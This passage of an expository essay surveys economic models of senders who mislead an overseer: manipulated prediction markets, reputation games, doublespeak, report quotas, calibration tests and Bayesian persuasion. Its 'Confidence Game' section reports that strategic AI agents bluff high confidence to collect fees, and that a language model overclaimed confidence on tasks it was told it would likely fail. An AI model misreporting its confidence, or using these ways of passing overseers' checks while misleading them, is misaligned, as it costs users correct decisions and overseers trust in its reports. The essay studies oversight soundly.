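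Larger rewards for accuracy reduce the shift. If the overseer multiplies the score by M, the shift falls to k/(2M), so keeping it at or below 0.05 requires M to be at least ten times k. As with the guarantee on projects, the overseer only needs to know an upper limit on the stake. But it may not be able to afford the reward. If moving the forecast from 0 to 1 would earn the sender a million pounds, ten million would have to depend on accuracy.

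Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, proposes paying forecasters to offset their stake in the decision. In one example, a mayor must choose between holding a ceremony in the park and renting a banquet hall, and the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. The mayor will rent the hall if the reported chance of rain exceeds 0.5, and the rental is worth 0.04 to the forecaster. She can offset this by paying the usual quadratic score plus 0.04 whenever she chooses the park. The forecaster then gains 0.04 either way, so honest reporting is optimal again.

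If the mayor knows nothing of the family connection and pays only the score, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is p can secure the rental by reporting just over 0.5. This lowers the expected score by about (0.5 − p)², so the forecaster gains by misreporting when p is between 0.3 and 0.5. A forecaster who puts the chance below 0.3 still reports it truthfully. The mayor's mistakes therefore occur close to her threshold, where choosing the wrong venue does her relatively little harm. Boutilier proves that a decision maker who is unsure of the expert's stake cannot in general guarantee truthful reports. But if that uncertainty is bounded, so are the expert's misreporting and the decision maker's loss. The bounds are tighter if the payment drops most sharply for inaccuracy near the thresholds where the decision changes.

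### A trader who pays to be believed

In a prediction market, traders bet on an event and others read the price as a forecast. In *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives* (2011), Chen, Gao and colleagues study what happens when a trader also gains from the decision that the price informs. In their motivating case, a health agency uses a market on the coming flu season to decide how much vaccine to buy, and a vaccine manufacturer trades in the same market. The proofs and examples are in the paper's 2014 journal version.

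The market pays traders by a scoring rule. A trader who moves the market's probability from f to f′ earns log f′ − log f if the event happens and log(1 − f′) − log(1 − f) if it doesn't. A trader who trades only once and has no outside interest does best by moving the market's probability to her own.

Alice trades first and Bob second. Each has a private signal about the event, favourable or unfavourable. Alice also receives an outside payoff that rises with the final price, and Bob knows this. In the worked example, that payoff equals the final price. An honest Alice would move the price to 0.64 after a favourable signal and 0.54 after an unfavourable one. Bob then combines what he infers about her signal with his own. If his signal is favourable, the correct final price is 1 when hers is favourable and 0.9 when it isn't. If his is unfavourable, the correct price is 0.1 when hers is favourable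 and 0 when it isn't. Convincing Bob that her signal is favourable therefore raises Alice's outside payoff by 0.1, whichever signal he has.

When she has bad news, moving the price to 0.64 instead of 0.54 lowers her expected winnings by only 0.021. She would do this if Bob believed her, so full honesty is not an equilibrium.

However, Alice can bid higher. If her news is bad, moving the price to 0.747 would cost her the whole 0.1 she could gain by deceiving Bob. If her news is good, the same move costs her only 0.028, because 0.747 is closer to her own probability. So she moves the price to 0.747 when her news is good and to 0.54 when it is bad. Bob can then tell which news she has. He corrects the overshoot and earns the money Alice gave up, and the final price reflects all the information the two of them have. Chen and colleagues compare this with Spence's model of education, in which able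 workers take more schooling than they need so that less able workers won't find it worthwhile to imitate them.

Separation requires that Alice be willing to bid at least as high with good news as with bad. This always holds if the two traders' signals are independent. Chen and colleagues construct a case where it fails, so no separating equilibrium exists. When Alice has bad news in this case, Bob almost always has good news, so deceiving him would move the price from near 0 to near 1, but she has almost nothing to gain from convincing him when her own news is good.

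Even where separation is possible, the traders may not reach it. The worked example has another equilibrium, in which Alice moves the price to 0.64 whatever her signal and Bob learns nothing from her. Chen and colleagues argue that separating equilibria are often more plausible, partly because they maximise the traders' combined payoff when the outside payoff is a convex function of the price. But nine in ten of Alice's signals are favourable here, and separating costs her 0.025 on average, against 0.002 for pooling. Her expected outside payoff is the same either way, so she would prefer to pool.

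The result changes when Bob is unsure whether Alice has an outside stake. An Alice with good news and no stake moves the price to 0.64, since she has no reason to give up trading profit to convince Bob. If Bob took 0.64 as proof of good news, an Alice with bad news and a stake would also choose it, losing 0.021 to gain 0.1. Chen and colleagues prove that no equilibrium separates these two types, however small the probability of a stake, provided the stake is large enough to make imitation worthwhile. The costly bid still shows Bob that Alice has good news, but she has a reason to make it only if she has a stake.

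Suppose Alice has an outside stake with probability one fifth. Then there is an equilibrium in which she chooses 0.64 unless she has bad news and no stake. When Bob sees 0.64, he is 98% sure that her news is good. If his own signal is favourable, he sets the final price at 0.998 instead of 1. Much more information would be lost if bad news and outside stakes were common.

### A manipulator who improves the price

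Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, a manipulator wants to push the price towards a target that the other traders do not know. The average target does not affect prices, because the other traders expect the average push and offset it, as an overseer who knows k subtracts k/2. Greater uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate on average.

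The reason is that other traders profit from betting against a manipulator. *Rah Price Manipulators*, a blog post defending the result, describes manipulators as essentially noise traders, whose orders are unrelated to the asset's value. More noise trading lets informed traders earn more, so more traders find it worthwhile to become informed.

Hanson and Oprea build on a standard model of trading by Kyle, whose simplest version shows the size of the effect. The asset's value has a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of σ. If n traders know the value, each expects a profit of σ/[(n + 1)√n], and the price misses a share 1/(n + 1) of the variation in value. Let it cost 0.19 to learn the value. With σ = 1, two traders pay for the information, since each earns 0.24 and a third would bring that down to 0.14. Now a manipulator with an unpredictable target doubles σ. The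 effect depends on how the informed traders can respond:

| Response to the manipulator | Share of variation that the price misses |
|---|---|
| Before the manipulator arrives | 1/3 |
| The two informed traders cannot bet more | 2/3 |
| The two informed traders bet more, but nobody joins them | 1/3 |
| Two more traders pay for the information | 1/5 |

The improvement comes entirely from new people learning the facts. Without them, the manipulator at best does no harm, and if the informed traders are short of money, the price becomes less accurate. Hanson and Oprea assume that nobody faces a budget limit and that everyone knows how strongly the manipulator cares about the price, but not which price it wants. *Rah Price Manipulators* also acknowledges that a single manipulative trade can move the price, and its claim is only about average accuracy.

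The two models differ mainly in who can learn the facts. Hanson and Oprea's traders can investigate the asset and don't need to work out what the manipulator knows. Bob can learn Alice's signal only from her trade, and doubt about her motives makes that trade harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues also ask whether the final price reflects every signal, while Hanson and Oprea measure average error. The same market could lose part of what Alice knows and still become more accurate because others did more research.

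A commenter on *Rah Price Manipulators* asked how an insider could prove that she was not a manipulator if ordinary research pointed to a probability of 65% but data only she could obtain pointed to 64%. The reply only repeated the distinction between a single trade and the average. In Chen and colleagues' model, the insider can prove it by overpaying if the market knows what she stands to gain. But an insider with no outside stake has no reason to overpay, even when the market suspects that she has one.

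Hanson and Oprea's result is therefore most promising for an overseer when other people can investigate the same question and have the money to act on what they find. A sender with exclusive knowledge is in Alice's position. Even when such a sender is rewarded for accuracy, the overseer can interpret its report only to the extent that they can bound the sender's stake.

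## Repeated reports, reputation and checks on the record

An overseer who consults the same sender repeatedly can keep a record of its reports. A sender who wants to influence later decisions then risks losing that influence by lying now, even if the overseer doesn't reward accuracy or penalize lying. How much this risk matters to the sender depends on how much it cares about those later decisions, which the overseer may not know either.

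### Telling the truth until a lie pays

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models an overseer who is unsure of a sender's motives. The sender knows the facts and is either a friend, who tells the truth, or an enemy, who wants the opposite of what the overseer wants. The overseer learns the facts after each decision, so one lie exposes an enemy. An enemy therefore builds credibility with accurate reports and lies when the gain exceeds the value of the credibility it would lose.

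A version with only two decisions shows when this happens. In each, the state θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The overseer chooses a number a and loses x(a − θ)², where x is the importance of the decision. An enemy gains whatever the overseer loses, and four senders in five are friends.

At the last decision, an enemy has no reason to protect its reputation, so it lies. An overseer who still thinks the sender is a friend with probability 0.8 chooses 0.8 after a report of 1 and 0.2 after a report of 0, so the enemy gains 0.64x by lying. An overseer who has already exposed the enemy ignores the report and chooses 0.5, so the enemy gains only 0.25x.

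Suppose the later decision is three times as important as the early one. An enemy that lies early gains 1 at once and 0.75 later, or 1.75 in total. If it tells the truth early, it gains nothing at first but 1.92 later, so it tells the truth. Friends also tell the truth, so the overseer learns nothing about the sender from the accurate report. The probability that the sender is a friend is still 0.8 when the important decision arrives.

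If the two decisions are equally important, an enemy lies about 83% of the time at the early one, and an accurate report there raises the probability that the reporter is a friend to 0.96. If the later decision is at least 2.56 times as important as the early one, an enemy never lies early, so an accurate early report is no evidence of good motives. How strongly a clean record suggests good motives therefore depends on whether an enemy would have had a reason to lie.

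The overseer still gains by listening. When the later decision is three times as important as the earlier one, the overseer's expected loss over both decisions is 0.48, compared with 1 if it ignores every report. Sobel offers the theory as a justification for long-term arrangements without binding contracts. The theory does not require the overseer to identify the enemy in advance.

### Honest mistakes as cover

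In Sobel's model, a single lie exposes an enemy only because friends are never wrong. Bénabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extend the model to senders whose private information is sometimes wrong. They find that an opportunist can then manipulate a market repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

Suppose the sender's information is right three times out of four. An honest sender is wrong 25% of the time, and one that always reverses its information is wrong 75% of the time. If the overseer initially puts the probability that the sender is honest at 0.80, one wrong report lowers it to 0.57, and one correct report after that restores it to 0.80.

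A sender that lies less often is much harder to catch. If it reverses one report in ten, its accuracy falls from 75% to 70%. The overseer would need about 300 reports before that gap reached two standard errors, and the sender could save its lies for the decisions it cares about most. The 300 reports help only if the overseer knows that an honest sender would be right 75% of the time. If an honest sender could plausibly be right only 70% of the time, the overseer can't tell whether this one is lying by collecting more reports.

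How often an opportunist lies depends on its reputation. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, works through a case in which a biased adviser cares ten times as much about a later decision as about the current one. The adviser lies most of the time when its reputation is very low or very high, because one report would hardly change it, and tells the truth to build its reputation when it is in between. An overseer who relaxes once an adviser has an excellent record may therefore relax just when a biased adviser has the most reason to lie.

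### An honest sender who avoids looking biased

Sobel assumes that the honest sender always tells the truth, as do Bénabou and Laroque. Morris lets the honest sender choose whether to tell the truth, and finds that concern for reputation can make it lie too.

The state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the adviser has a private signal that is right with probability γ. The overseer chooses a number equal to the probability it gives to state 1. A good adviser wants what the overseer wants, while a bad one always wants that number to be as high as possible. After choosing, the overseer sees the true state, revises its opinion of the adviser and consults the same adviser about a new question.

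Take γ = 0.75, with four advisers in five good. If good advisers report their signals truthfully and bad ones always say "1", the probability that the adviser is good changes from 0.80 to the following values:

| Report | The state turns out to be 1 | The state turns out to be 0 |
|---|---|---|
| "1" | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| "0" | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Bad advisers say "1" more often than good ones, so an adviser who says "1" loses reputation even if she is right, and one who says "0" gains reputation even if she is wrong. In one of Morris's examples, a Cold War analyst who favours better relations with Cuba but has no sympathy for communism has a reason to keep quiet about Cuba so that the government will listen to her on other matters.

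With these numbers, though, a good adviser whose signal is 1 lies only if the later decision matters at least about 34 times as much to her as the current one. If only half of all advisers are good, the figure falls to about 12. Such a ratio is unlikely between two similar decisions, but more plausible between one routine question and a long career of advising. Morris notes that concern for reputation does harm when the current decision is relatively unimportant, so the harm is small.

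If the later decision matters enough, the early report conveys no information. When good advisers often say "0" against their own signal, the overseer reacts less to "0", so a false "0" does less harm to the current decision and good advisers are more tempted to give one. Bad advisers also lose their reason to say "1", since it would damage their reputation and hardly influence the overseer.

Whether an overseer should keep a record therefore depends on the balance of three effects. A record may lead a bad adviser to give less biased advice to protect its reputation, and it may help the overseer learn whether an adviser is good or bad, but it may also lead a good adviser to withhold what it knows. Morris shows that any of these effects can dominate.

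The result depends on the overseer suspecting a bias in one known direction. If the bad adviser is an enemy like Sobel's, who wants the wrong decision in every state, a good adviser loses no reputation by telling the truth. If advisers have perfect information, or can later prove what they knew, there is also an equilibrium in which every adviser who cares enough about the future tells the truth. The distortion mainly affects expert judgements that nobody can reconstruct afterwards.

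### Unlimited messages about one fact

In the models so far, the overseer learns the truth after each decision. Cheng and Hsiaw (2023), in *Bayesian Doublespeak*, remove this feedback. The sender receives an endless series of private signals about one unchanging fact and sends a message after each. The overseer hears all the messages and then acts. If it knew the sender was honest, the number of messages would make it certain of the truth.

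Suppose a fact is either 1 or 0, and each signal about it is right 75% of the time. An honest sender's messages are 75% ones if the fact is 1, and 25% ones if it is 0. A sender who wants the overseer to believe 1 regardless of the truth can ignore its signals and send random messages, 75% of them ones. Cheng and Hsiaw call this doublespeak because the sender's messages match those an honest sender would send if the facts were different.

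Let ω be the overseer's initial probability that the fact is 1, and λ its probability that the sender is honest. After endless messages, 75% of them ones, the probability that the fact is 1 is

ω / [ω + (1 − ω)(1 − λ)]

With ω = 0.5 and λ = 0.8 this is 0.83, the same value the overseer in the project example reached after a single report of "good". In the 2022 version of *Bayesian Doublespeak*, Cheng and Hsiaw prove that, in general, repeated reports lead to the same outcomes as one message from a sender who knew the fact. Repetition removes the noise in the sender's signals, but the receiver is still unsure of the sender's motives.

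Cruder misinformation does less harm. Suppose a dishonest sender sends ones 60% of the time when the fact is 1 and 40% of the time when it is 0. An overseer who understands this strategy can decode the messages perfectly, since no honest sender produces either frequency. The overseer fails to learn the fact only if some type of sender sends pure noise or matches the frequency another type would produce under the opposite fact.

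Bad senders have an incentive to do this. Cheng and Hsiaw show that full learning is possible only if both potential types of sender want the overseer to act on the truth. If neither does, the overseer learns nothing. If only one does, every informative equilibrium involves doublespeak.

A malevolent sender, who wants the overseer to get the fact wrong, reverses each of its signals instead of sending noise. When 75% of messages are ones, the overseer then cannot distinguish an honest sender reporting a 1 from a malevolent one hiding a 0. If ω is 0.5, an overseer who gives the sender a 0.8 chance of being honest ends up 80% sure that the fact is 1, while one who gives it a 0.2 chance ends up 80% sure that it is 0. Both reasoned correctly from the same messages, and more messages will not bring their beliefs closer.

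In this model, the option to pay for a fact-check does not prevent doublespeak, because only some overseers find the check worth its cost and the sender can still mislead the others. If senders also care about being thought honest, full learning becomes possible with more kinds of sender, but for other kinds the only equilibrium left is one where messages convey nothing.

A regulator would sometimes do better to allow one message than an unlimited number. If a malevolent sender's only signal is wrong, the sender reverses it and accidentally tells the truth. Over an endless series of messages, such accidents cannot change the overall impression.

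### Bluffing about ability: the Confidence Game

A dishonest sender is even harder to detect when the overseer is unsure what an honest one can do. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who must decide whether to hand each task to an AI agent or do it herself. The agent may be honest or strategic, and may have high or low ability. It privately knows whether the task is easy or hard for it, and it reports high or low confidence. An honest agent reports what it knows, but a strategic one wants the fee, which it earns whenever the user delegates, whether or not it succeeds.

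Suppose a completed task is worth 10 to the user, doing it herself costs 6 and the fee is 2. She should delegate if the agent's chance of success is above 0.6. The agent succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. More able agents find 70% of tasks easy and less able ones 30%. The two kinds of agent are equally common.

Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by strategic agents is not an equilibrium in either round of their two-round game. If the user assumed that every report was honest, she would take high confidence to mean that the task was easy. If the agent then failed, she would assume this was one of the 10% of easy tasks that fail, and would not think less of the agent's honesty or ability. With no loss of reputation to deter it, a strategic agent could claim high confidence on a hard task, collect the fee and fail 70% of the time.

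A suspicious user learns from failures, but not always enough to change her decision. Suppose 80% of agents are honest and she expects strategic ones to claim high confidence every time. If an agent claims high confidence and then fails, the probability that it is honest falls from 0.80 to 0.33. If it claims high confidence again, its chance of success is still 0.64, so she delegates again. Arghal and colleagues call such a reputation robust. When the user delegates only on high reports, a strategic agent with a robust reputation bluffs on every hard task, however much it values the future.

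If only half of all agents are honest, the same failure lowers the chance of success after another confident claim to 0.59, so the user stops delegating. A bluff then has a 70% chance of costing the agent its next fee. The agent bluffs every time if the current fee is worth more to it than 70% of the next one. Otherwise it bluffs on about two thirds of hard tasks, the rate at which one failure leaves the user indifferent between trusting it again and not. It cannot stop bluffing altogether, because the user would then attribute failures to bad luck and bluffing would become safe.

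This bluffing rate rises with the user's trust in the agent's honesty and ability. Making the agent more patient doesn't change it, because in equilibrium the user forgives a patient agent's failures more often.

The user also learns nothing about tasks she keeps for herself. An agent that expects to fail can protect its record by honestly reporting low confidence. It would gain from hiding an easy task only if she took low confidence to be at least as good a sign as high confidence, which can happen only if honest agents are a minority.

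The user in this model never delegates a task just to test the agent, and the fee does not depend on success. A user who could run such tests or tie the fee to success would have a remedy that the theorem leaves out. Arghal and colleagues also put a language model in the agent's role, and it often claimed high confidence on tasks it had been told it would probably fail.

### Counting how often the sender says "good"

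An overseer who never learns how their decisions turn out can still count reports. Suppose a sender reports on 100 projects, and the overseer knows that half are good. The overseer can require the sender to say "good" exactly 50 times, so the sender can't praise every project.

If the sender gains equally from any approval, it has no reason to mislabel projects, because it gets 50 approvals whichever ones it names. But if it wants ten particular bad projects approved, it can call those "good" and ten good ones "bad", which keeps the number of "good" reports at 50. Accuracy among those reports falls to 80%. The overseer in the project example approves any project with at least a 0.75 probability of being good, so it would approve all 50 even if it knew about the swap. The overseer's gain falls from 50 units to 10, since the 40 good projects earn one unit each and the ten bad ones lose three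 each.

Renault, Solan and Vieille (2012), in *Dynamic Sender-Receiver Games*, show how such a quota can work in a long relationship where the overseer never observes payoffs. In one of their examples, restated in terms of projects, the sender gets 2 from any approval, 1 from the refusal of a good project, and between 1 and 2, say 1.5, from the refusal of a bad one. In a single round the sender always wants approval, so the overseer learns nothing from its report. Over a long block of rounds, the overseer follows the reports until the sender has used up its quota of "good" or "bad" reports. For the rest of the block, the overseer refuses every project if the "good" quota ran out, or approves every project if the "bad" quota did.

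An honest sender averages 1.75 per round under this rule, compared with 1.5 for one that reverses every label. The overseer's average payoff rises from 1 to nearly 1.5. The sender would prefer that the overseer ignore its reports and approve everything, but under the quota it does best by reporting truthfully.

Now suppose that refusing a bad project is worth only 0.5 to the sender. The sender's average payoff is then 1.25 from honest reports and still 1.5 from reversing every label, so the sender would mislabel every project and pass the check. An overseer who sees only the reports could not tell these two senders apart, because both say "good" half the time.

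Quotas also force honest senders to mislabel a few projects. If each of 100 projects is independently good with probability one half, the number of good ones differs from the quota of 50 by about four on average, so an honest sender has to mislabel about four. With 10,000 projects the average rises to about 40, but the share falls from 4% to 0.4%, which is why Renault and colleagues use long blocks.

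In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) turn this reasoning into a general test. They call a reporting policy credible if the sender cannot gain by changing which cases get which message while keeping the frequency of each message the same. In two of their examples, 30 of every 100 cases are high quality and 70 are low quality, and the overseer accepts a case if it is at least 50% likely to be high quality. The sender announces that it will pass all 30 high-quality cases and 30 low-quality ones, and fail the other 40.

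In one example, the sender is a used-car dealer. A sale is worth 2 to the dealer whatever the quality of the car, and an unsold car is worth 1 if it is good and nothing if it is bad. In the other, the sender is a school that gains 2 when an employer hires a strong student, 1 when it hires a weak one and nothing otherwise. Each could secretly fail all 30 high-quality cases and pass 60 low-quality ones instead:

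| Sender | Payoff from the announced policy | Payoff after the swap | Cases passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used-car dealer | 120 | 150 | 60 in both |
| School | 90 | 60 | 60 in both |

The dealer gains by swapping because it keeps the good cars. Buyers who understand this stop believing the passes, so the dealer sells no cars in any equilibrium. The school would lose by swapping, so employers can rely on its announced policy even though they see only the distribution of grades.

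Suppose the overseer accepts a high-quality case and rejects a low-quality one. The policy is credible if swapping the two decisions would not raise the sender's total payoff. The dealer's total would rise from 2 + 0 to 2 + 1, so the policy fails the test. It passes for the school, whose total would fall from 2 + 0 to 1 + 0. Lin and Liu prove that with more qualities and decisions, checking all such swaps is enough, provided they include longer cycles in which each case takes the next one's decision. If higher quality always makes the overseer keener to accept but makes the sender less keen on acceptance, the sender cannot credibly convey any useful information.

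To interpret a passed frequency check, an overseer therefore needs to know whether the sender gains more from approval of good cases or of bad ones. Knowing how strongly the sender wants approval is not enough, because the dealer and the school both want as many approvals as they can get.

Every policy is credible for a sender whose payoff doesn't depend on the facts. But that sender is only indifferent to swapping, so a slight private preference could make it swap. The same is true of cheap talk under transparent motives.

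A credible policy need not be honest either. The school passes 30 weak students by design. The persuasion rule from the project example, which passes every good project and one in three bad ones, is also credible if the sender gains equally from every approval.

### What outcome data add

Checking outcomes reveals swaps that counting reports does not. A buyer who expects half of the passed cars to be good will notice after a few purchases if none are. In the example with 100 projects, the overseer sees ten of the 50 approved projects fail.

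Honest mistakes could have produced the same record, as with the inspector's findings in the project example. If all ten failures were projects that benefited the sender, that would suggest a motive, but the overseer could see this pattern only if it knew something about the sender's stakes.

Even an ideal check against outcomes leaves a sender considerable freedom. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) studies an overseer who sees every outcome and tests whether a sender's forecasts are calibrated, meaning that events forecast at 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other figure. The overseer acts on the forecasts as long as they pass the test and penalises the sender heavily if they fail.

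In one example, each day's weather matches the previous day's with probability 0.8. A truthful forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. Over ten days, a vaguer forecaster says 60% on five days, three of them wet, and 40% on the other five, two of them wet. Both are calibrated, but a third forecaster, who says 100% after a wet day and 0% after a dry one, fails the calibration test because the weather changes on about one day in five.

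Calibration rules out false claims but permits vague ones, so the vaguer forecaster can keep passing by mixing days in the right proportions. If it says 60% on two days with a true chance of 80% for every day with a true chance of 20%, the true chances average 60%. Jain and Perchet prove that in the long run a sender can pass with any set of forecasts made by merging truthful ones, provided that each merged forecast equals the average of the true probabilities behind it.

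That lets a sender get everything it could get in Bayesian persuasion, even without the power to commit. Suppose half of 300 projects are good and the sender knows which. It forecasts a 75% chance of success for all 150 good projects and 50 of the bad ones, and 0% for the remaining 100. Of the 200 projects with a 75% forecast, exactly 150 are good, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The overseer approves all 200, gaining 150 units on the good ones and losing 150 on the bad ones. Its net gain is zero, the same as if it had refused every project.

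Outcome data do protect the overseer from doing worse than it would by repeating the best single decision every time. Jain and Perchet show that this holds in the long run for an overseer who follows calibrated forecasts. In the project example, the best single decision is to refuse everything, which earns zero. If the overseer had only a count of reports, a sender with the dealer's incentives could cause it a large loss.

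Passing a calibration test does not prove expertise either. Jain and Perchet cite a result by Foster and Vohra that a forecaster who knows nothing about the process being forecast can still produce calibrated forecasts. A forecaster who does know the process can choose which calibrated forecasts to give, and so get more of what it wants.

An overseer who knew that the sender could recognise every bad project would have reason to object to the 75% forecasts. But an honest sender with a poorer test that passes every good project and a third of the bad ones would issue the same forecasts with the same results. An overseer who doesn't know how much the sender knows therefore cannot tell from the record of forecasts and outcomes whether the sender withheld information or never had it.

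## Persuasion: what choice data reveal about a hidden sender

When a sender commits to a reporting rule, as in Bayesian persuasion, that rule affects the overseer's decisions. An outside analyst who later learns the facts of each case can sometimes use those decisions to work out what the sender wanted.

### A prosecutor who never lies

The main example in *Bayesian Persuasion* is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict a defendant. Both initially think the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides which witnesses to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but he must by law report everything he finds.

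Without an investigation the judge acquits everyone, and with a perfectly informative one she convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor's best investigation always incriminates a guilty defendant, and incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7. Over 1,000 cases the verdicts are as follows:

| | Guilty | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence incriminates, judge convicts | 300 | 300 |
| Evidence exonerates, judge acquits | 0 | 400 |

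The judge convicts 60% of defendants although she knows that 70% are innocent and knows why the prosecutor designed the investigation this way. Half of the defendants it incriminates are guilty, which leaves her indifferent between convicting and acquitting them, and the model assumes that she then does what the prosecutor prefers. No investigation could secure more convictions, because she will convict a group of defendants only if at least half of them are guilty, and only 30% of all defendants are.

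The judge gains nothing from the information. She reaches 700 correct verdicts, as many as she would by acquitting everyone without looking at the evidence. All 600 incriminating reports accurately describe what the investigation found, so the manipulation lies in the choice of investigation.

Commitment is plausible where law or procedure enforces it. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and major medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone. The overseer also has to know the rule. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) studies a receiver who must learn it over repeated rounds, so the sender must balance hiding information against making the rule easy to infer. The judge could benefit from having to learn the rule this way. Since she is exactly at her threshold, a slight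 overestimate of how often the investigation incriminates the innocent would lead her to acquit everyone. If the prosecutor left a margin for error by incriminating only 200 innocent defendants, he would get 500 convictions and the judge would reach 800 just verdicts.

### Working backwards from decisions

The judge knows what the prosecutor wants. In *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion*, Mensch (2026) asks what an analyst can infer without knowing the sender's payoffs, or even whether there is a sender. The analyst knows the overseer's payoffs, the prior probabilities and how often the overseer makes each decision in each state.

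The analyst can calculate from such data what the overseer must have believed. Half of the defendants the judge convicted were guilty, so if she convicted on a single kind of evidence, she put the probability of guilt at 0.5 when she convicted. Economists call this probability the revealed posterior. One of Mensch's two axioms, "No Improving Action Switches", requires each decision to be the best one given its revealed posterior. If only 40% of the convicted defendants had been guilty, the judge would have done better to acquit them all, and no information could explain her verdicts.

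Data that satisfy this axiom do not yet reveal anything about a sender. Every reporting rule is optimal for a sender who is indifferent between all decisions, so such a sender fits any data in which the overseer chooses optimally. Mensch therefore tests for a sender who informs the overseer only when it does strictly better than by saying nothing. This restriction excludes little, because only a few special combinations of payoffs make a sender exactly indifferent between informing and staying silent.

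The new axiom says that no other set of beliefs consistent with the same prior would lead the overseer to make each decision as often as before in each state, yet leave the overseer uninformed in some cases where the original rule did not. If such a set existed, any sender would get the same payoff from it as from the original rule, whatever its preferences, because the same decisions would go with the same facts. But a sender who gains from informing could do better in the cases where the overseer was left uninformed, so the original rule could not have been its best one. Mensch proves that data fit a strictly gaining sender if and only if they satisfy both axioms.

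### Decisions that no persuader would produce

Mensch's first example, restated here as a funding decision, fails the test. The overseer refuses a project if the probability that it is good is below 0.2, and makes a small grant between 0.2 and 0.6, a medium one between 0.6 and 0.8 and a large one above 0.8. The prior is 0.5, so an uninformed overseer would make a small grant. The analyst observes these decisions over 1,000 projects:

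| | Good projects | Bad projects | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small grant | 300 | 450 | 0.4 |
| Medium grant | 200 | 50 | 0.8 |

Each decision is optimal at its revealed posterior. We could divide the 750 small grants into a group of 500, half for good projects, and a group of 250, with 50 for good projects and 200 for bad ones. The overseer would still be willing to make a small grant in both groups, since the probability that a project is good is 0.5 in the first and 0.2 in the second. A sender could therefore have produced the same grants while telling the overseer nothing about 500 of the projects.

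Let V be the sender's average payoff in the data and N its average payoff from silence. The average payoff is N in the 500 uninformed cases, so it is 2V − N in the other 500. Those other cases also contain equal numbers of good and bad projects, so the sender could have averaged 2V − N by treating all 1,000 projects the same way. That is more than V whenever V exceeds N. With the payoffs Mensch uses for illustration, the sender averages 0.5 under the observed rule, 0.2 from silence and 0.8 under the better rule.

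The sender made its bad news too mild, lowering the overseer's probability to 0.4 when it could have lowered it to 0.2 and still received the small grant. A larger drop would have left more good projects for winning medium grants.

If the overseer always chooses from the same menu, optimal decisions can fail the test only if the overseer sometimes makes its default decision after receiving information that could have been stronger in the same direction without changing the decision. The prosecutor's data pass because the judge is certain that the defendants she acquits are innocent, so the evidence of their innocence could not have been stronger. Data in which the overseer never makes its default decision always pass, so a single menu provides a rather weak test.

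Data from several menus can rule out every possible set of sender payoffs, even if the data from each menu alone do not. In another of Mensch's examples, the prior is again 0.5, and the overseer prefers a when the probability is below 1/3, b when it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and c when it is above 2/3. When the overseer can choose only between a and b, or only between b and c, the sender reveals everything. When all three options are available, the sender reveals only enough to move the probability to 1/3 or 2/3, and the overseer chooses a or c. Let F be the sender's payoff from revealing everything with three options, G its payoff from the partial information it gives, and B its payoff from leaving the overseer uninformed with b. The decisions from the two smaller menus imply that F exceeds B and that G is at most (2F + B)/3, which is less than F. The decisions from the full menu imply that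 G is at least F, so no single set of payoffs fits all three menus.

Passing the test does not prove that there is a sender, because the overseer may have gathered the information itself. Mensch compares persuasion with rational inattention, the theory that people weigh the value of information against the effort of acquiring it. Rational inattention can explain the funding data, but persuasion cannot. Another example fits persuasion but not rational inattention. In it, full information is worth 0.19 to the overseer in one menu and 0.33 in another, yet the overseer is fully informed in the first and uninformed in the second. An overseer gathering its own information would not learn everything where information is worth less and nothing where it is worth more, but a sender might want the overseer informed only in the first case.

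### When full revelation is evidence of good motives

Suppose the overseer always makes the right decision. This is consistent with a sender who has the same payoffs as the overseer, since that sender would reveal everything. Mensch shows that it is sometimes inconsistent with a sender who has transparent motives, meaning one who cares about the decision but not about the facts.

In a restated version of the example, an overseer considers two projects. Either the first is sound, the second is sound, or neither is, with equal probability. The overseer gains 2 by approving a sound project, loses 3 by approving an unsound one, and gets 0 by refusing both. It therefore approves a project if that project is at least 60% likely to be sound. In the data, the overseer approves the sound project whenever there is one and otherwise refuses both.

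Suppose a sender with transparent motives gains y if the overseer approves the first project and z if it approves the second, compared with what the sender gets if the overseer refuses both. The sender earns (y + z)/3 on average by revealing everything, which beats silence only if y + z is positive. But it could also name the sound project when there is one and pick a project at random when there is none. Over 900 cases, it would then recommend each project 450 times, and 300 of each 450 recommendations would be right. The overseer would always follow the recommendation, because two thirds is above 60%, and the sender would earn (y + z)/2 on average. A sender with transparent motives who gained from informing the overseer would therefore never have admitted that both projects were unsound.

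Mensch's test allows more rearrangements for senders of this kind. Because the sender is indifferent to which cases get which decision, a rearrangement has to preserve only how often the overseer makes each decision overall, not how often it does so in each state. The same indifference makes any reporting policy credible for such a sender when the overseer checks only how often the sender sends each message.

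### What the data leave open

Even data that pass the test usually fit a range of sender payoffs. Multiplying all of a sender's payoffs by ten would not change which rule is best for it, so the analyst cannot learn how large the stakes are. An overseer who wants to deter misreporting by paying for accuracy needs an upper limit on the sender's stake, and this kind of data cannot provide one.

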